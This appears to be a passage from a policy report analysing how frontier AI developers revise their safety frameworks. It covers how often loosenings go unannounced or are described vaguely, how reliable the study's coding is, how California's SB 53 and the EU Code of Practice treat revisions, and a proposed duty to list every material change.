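Some changes never appear in a changelog because the developer doesn't issue a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but two in Meta's framework were material. In one, from March 2025, Meta deleted "match or" from its description of the models the framework covered, so the framework then covered only models that exceeded the most capable existing ones. A reader who had downloaded version 1.1 in February would have had no reason to download it again.

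### Loosenings and vague descriptions

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments loosened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. No single company accounts for this, since the share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out. Two of Zhu's choices raise the figure. Zhu codes changes that both loosen and tighten a commitment as loosenings, and excluding those 54 changes lowers the share to 70%. Zhu also leaves out new commitments, and the share would be 48% if all 173 of them counted as tightenings.

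The next table shows how developers described each kind of change in the eight revisions they explained.

| Kind of change | Number | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened, removed or relocated | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Tightened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 38% | 35% | 27% |

On the strict measure, 70% of loosenings and 52% of tightenings were silent. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore omitted the two kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to describe a loosening vaguely. In a typical example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader can't tell from the entry whether the reviews became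 more or less frequent.

By Zhu's significance test, a strict gap this large would occur about 2% of the time if direction made no difference. The test treats every change as independent, but the same few people usually write a whole changelog, and their habits affect every entry. Comparing whole revisions avoids this problem. Loosenings were silent more often than tightenings in seven of the eight revisions, and a fair coin would give at least seven heads in eight tosses about 3.5% of the time. This gives the finding some support, though a few of the comparisons are very weak. In Anthropic's February 2026 revision, 77% of loosenings were silent, compared with 75% of tightenings, and there were only four tightenings.

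Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, argued that specialisation keeps any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. If so, people writing a changelog would record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. That would explain omissions, but not why loosenings are reported less well than tightenings. Other scholars argue that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do, which would lead them to publicise new rules and say less about relaxed ones. Zhu thinks this second theory fits the difference better, but draws no conclusion about intent, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about what they added. Because the omission rates are nearly equal, the second theory is needed only to explain why loosenings are described more vaguely.

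### Whether a longer or more itemised account helps

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is by far the longest of the eight, at more than 14,000 words, yet by the strict measure it does not disclose two-thirds of the changes. DeepMind's account of version 3.1 has 358 words and the lowest strict disclosure rate. Across the eight revisions, this rate tends to fall as the number of separate items rises (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Its correlation with the length of the account is weaker, at −0.24.

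That is suggestive at most. With eight revisions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size to pass the conventional 5% test. The correlation also shrinks to −0.13 if one divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. Zhu likewise found a lower strict rate for changelogs than for prose accounts, 61% against 70%, but could not rule out chance.

Microsoft and DeepMind each published six items for revisions of similar size, but they ended up at opposite ends of the table because the content of their items differed. An item helps if it shows which commitment changed and how, but an item such as "adjusting the update cadence" shows only which commitment changed.

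A redline shows what changed but doesn't explain it. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marked the two material changes that its prose accounts had not clearly identified, but Zhu found that no company document stated whether they tightened or loosened the policy. Six of the 15 marked passages were editorial, so readers also had to pick out the important edits themselves. This is easy with 15 passages but much harder in a rewrite as large as version 3.0.

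### How far to trust the figures

One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding, and other Claude models later repeated parts of it as a check. Zhu wrote the coding rules, reviewed the results and settled the disputed entries. No second person coded independently. The models' agreement may therefore reflect shared tendencies, and some of the disclosures they coded were Anthropic's own. Zhu reports all this and has released the coding so that others can redo it.

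Agreement between coders is high on some questions and poor on one. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two models coded a sample of fifty entries and scored at least 0.94 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, and 0.92 on what had happened to the commitment. They scored 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

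The finding about direction depends on that distinction, because the gap between loosenings and tightenings appears only when partly announced changes count as silent. The finding held up in Zhu's rechecks, but coders found this distinction the hardest to draw.

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore much safer to say that about two-thirds of changes were not clearly announced than to say how many went completely unmentioned.

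Nobody has measured the same thing for other regulated documents, so it is unknown whether two-thirds is unusual. The figure is also an average over very different changes, since dropping a promise to pause and renaming a committee can each count as one change.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)*, 2025). Its rules on frameworks apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but the law doesn't set any.

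After a "material modification", the developer has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define the term. A developer could reasonably think that narrowing one footnote is not a material modification, even if a regulator would disagree.

The deadline also allows a developer to publish a change after releasing a model under the changed rules. Anthropic published its May 2025 exemption for insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If SB 53's 30-day deadline had been in force, the company could have published the exemption up to 22 days after the release.

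A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue for. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law makes breaking a rule slightly costly but leaves the developer free to change the rule first. This makes revision more tempting and its justification more important, but the law doesn't require the justification to be specific or open to checking.

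Other provisions may help indirectly. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. In principle, this covers an announcement that presents a loosened threshold as a tightened one. The law also protects certain safety staff who report violations to the Attorney General. These staff are the people most likely to know whether the published justification for a revision was the real one.

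### Which document the Californian duty covers

Some developers keep one framework for the public and another for the law, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, which closely follows the statute's wording. The legal duty to justify changes therefore probably applies to that document and not to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

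If so, Anthropic may have had no legal duty in February 2026 to justify withdrawing its commitment to pause, although it did so at length. Six days later it revised the compliance framework. According to the changelog, which Zhu reproduces, the company changed its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry doesn't indicate whether the company raised or lowered any tier. Outsiders can't compare the texts either, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework. SB 53 doesn't expressly require developers to keep old versions available.

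The two documents can also differ for a time. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in the Responsible Scaling Policy on 2 April 2026 and made the corresponding change in the compliance framework on 8 June, 67 days later.

Zhu observes that disclosure did not improve once SB 53 was in force. The strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five afterwards. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because three of the later revisions come from Meta, Microsoft and Naver, which have no earlier ones to compare. For Anthropic and DeepMind alone, the pooled rate was 61% before and 63% after, as Anthropic's rate fell and DeepMind's rose. And if Anthropic's legal duty applies to its compliance framework, Zhu measured a different document from the one the law covers.

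### What the European Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's drafters call it voluntary in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and developers may show compliance by other means. Developers that sign the code accept more detailed duties than California imposes.

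For any update, a signatory must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date. Describing "how" requires more than a justification, but a developer could satisfy it with a sentence about a whole class of safeguards, the kind of entry Zhu codes as partly announced. The signatory must also give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, unredacted access within five business days of the update being "confirmed". Under the Code, an update is confirmed once it has received the approvals required by the developer's own procedures.

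A signatory has to publish only a summarised version of its framework and updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore have a full changelog while outside trackers have to work from a summary.

Two less prominent duties bear on timing. In its framework, a developer must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier that its models have reached so far. If the developer then loosens that tier shortly before the estimated date, the AI Office can notice the timing without waiting for test results. The developer must also assess its framework at least every twelve months, starting from a model's market release, and record any failures to follow it and the reasons. These records would help to identify rules that a company broke before relaxing them.

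The Code also limits how far a revision can weaken the consequence of crossing a threshold. Signatories may continue developing or selling a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. A company that deleted every promise to pause from its own policy would still be bound by this rule for as long as it relied on the Code. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so it can weaken the rule by loosening them.

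### The duties and the five tests

| Duty | Test it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California: publish the modified framework within 30 days | Direction and disclosure | Readers need the old text, and must find the changes themselves |
| California: publish a justification | Reasons | It can be general and need not explain why the change came now |
| EU Code: changelog of how and why, with version number and date | Reasons and disclosure | It need not cover each change, and the public may get only a summary |
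| EU Code: full copy to the AI Office within five business days of approval | Disclosure, to the regulator | The Office has no stated power to refuse the update |
| EU Code: forecast of when a model will pass the next tier | Timing | The forecast is the developer's own |

The table omits approval because neither text requires anyone outside the company to approve a revision. Both require the developer to describe its process for updating the framework, but the developer designs that process.

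Neither clearly requires advance notice of a revision. The closest provision is in the Code, which requires a developer to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. If that also applies to a revised framework, the AI Office would have the text about a week before the release, because the developer has five business days after confirming it to send it. The Code doesn't make clear whether it does apply, and the notice would go to the regulator, not the public. These conclusions don't cover New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, which may treat revisions differently.

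The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers to request information, examine models or order recalls only since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Every framework revision in Zhu's inventory was made before that date.

Published accounts of the revisions discussed so far mention no penalty in California for any of them. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned how OpenAI interpreted its rules, not an edit to them, and the Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation. xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 may be a clearer test. If the revised document is the company's framework under SB 53, and if its 44 material changes amount to a material modification, xAI owed the public a justification by 30 July. In a September study, Zhu found no account of the revision. xAI may have published one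 somewhere less visible, which the Attorney General could check by writing to the company.

### A duty to list every material change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. This requirement would have exposed OpenAI's footnote on derived models and Anthropic's removal of cyberattacks from its list of capabilities under assessment. Neither company mentioned its change in its account of the revision.

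Compiling a list of changes seems to take little work. Anthropic's version 3.0 had 86 material changes, the most of any revision in the study. At half an hour each to describe and check, the list would take 43 hours. The developer already knows what it changed, while every outside reader now has to work it out. Classifying the changes also seems feasible, because it requires judging whether each one is material and in which direction it goes, not how well it was announced. Zhu's coders mostly agreed on materiality and direction.

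Developers would have two more serious objections. First, each entry would be a public statement that a regulator might call misleading, so lawyers would want to review it, and a company might delay useful corrections to avoid the trouble. Second, a developer with many precise commitments would produce a longer and more embarrassing list than one with a few vague ones, which penalises detail. A regulator could reduce the first problem by excusing honest mistakes about direction, as SB 53 already excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The second is harder to solve, and is a reason not to rank companies by the length of their lists.

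A company could also comply in form only. Zhu warns that a developer might issue a redline that marks every edit without flagging the important ones, yet also suggests that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty. These positions conflict because a redline doesn't label changes as stricter or looser. The list should be compulsory, with the redline attached. Developers would naturally describe a mixed change by its stricter part, so each entry should give both what became stricter and what became looser.

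xAI's June revision shows how legal wording can displace substance. Under the criterion that replaced its 50% limit on lying, the company determines whether "each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable". Those words match the Code's instruction to signatories almost exactly. But the Code tells developers to describe and justify their criteria, and a developer doesn't do that by repeating the instruction. A compulsory list could fill up with equally empty entries unless someone at the regulator reads them.

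The AI Office is in the best position to do so, since it receives the full text of each signatory's updates and could compile its own list, but it may lack the staff. In their 2025 statement, the Code's drafters urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and said its current employees constantly faced urgent deadlines. The Office would need far less time if developers wrote the list and it checked a sample.

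On balance, the duty is worth imposing if it covers every safety framework a developer publishes and old versions stay available. If it covered only the legal document, a company could still loosen its better-known policy without listing the change. Even a complete list would omit changes made without an edit, such as OpenAI's reading of its cyber rule in February 2026. It also wouldn't show who approved a change or what the company knew at the time, so regulators would have to ask for those facts separately, including the dates needed for the timing test.
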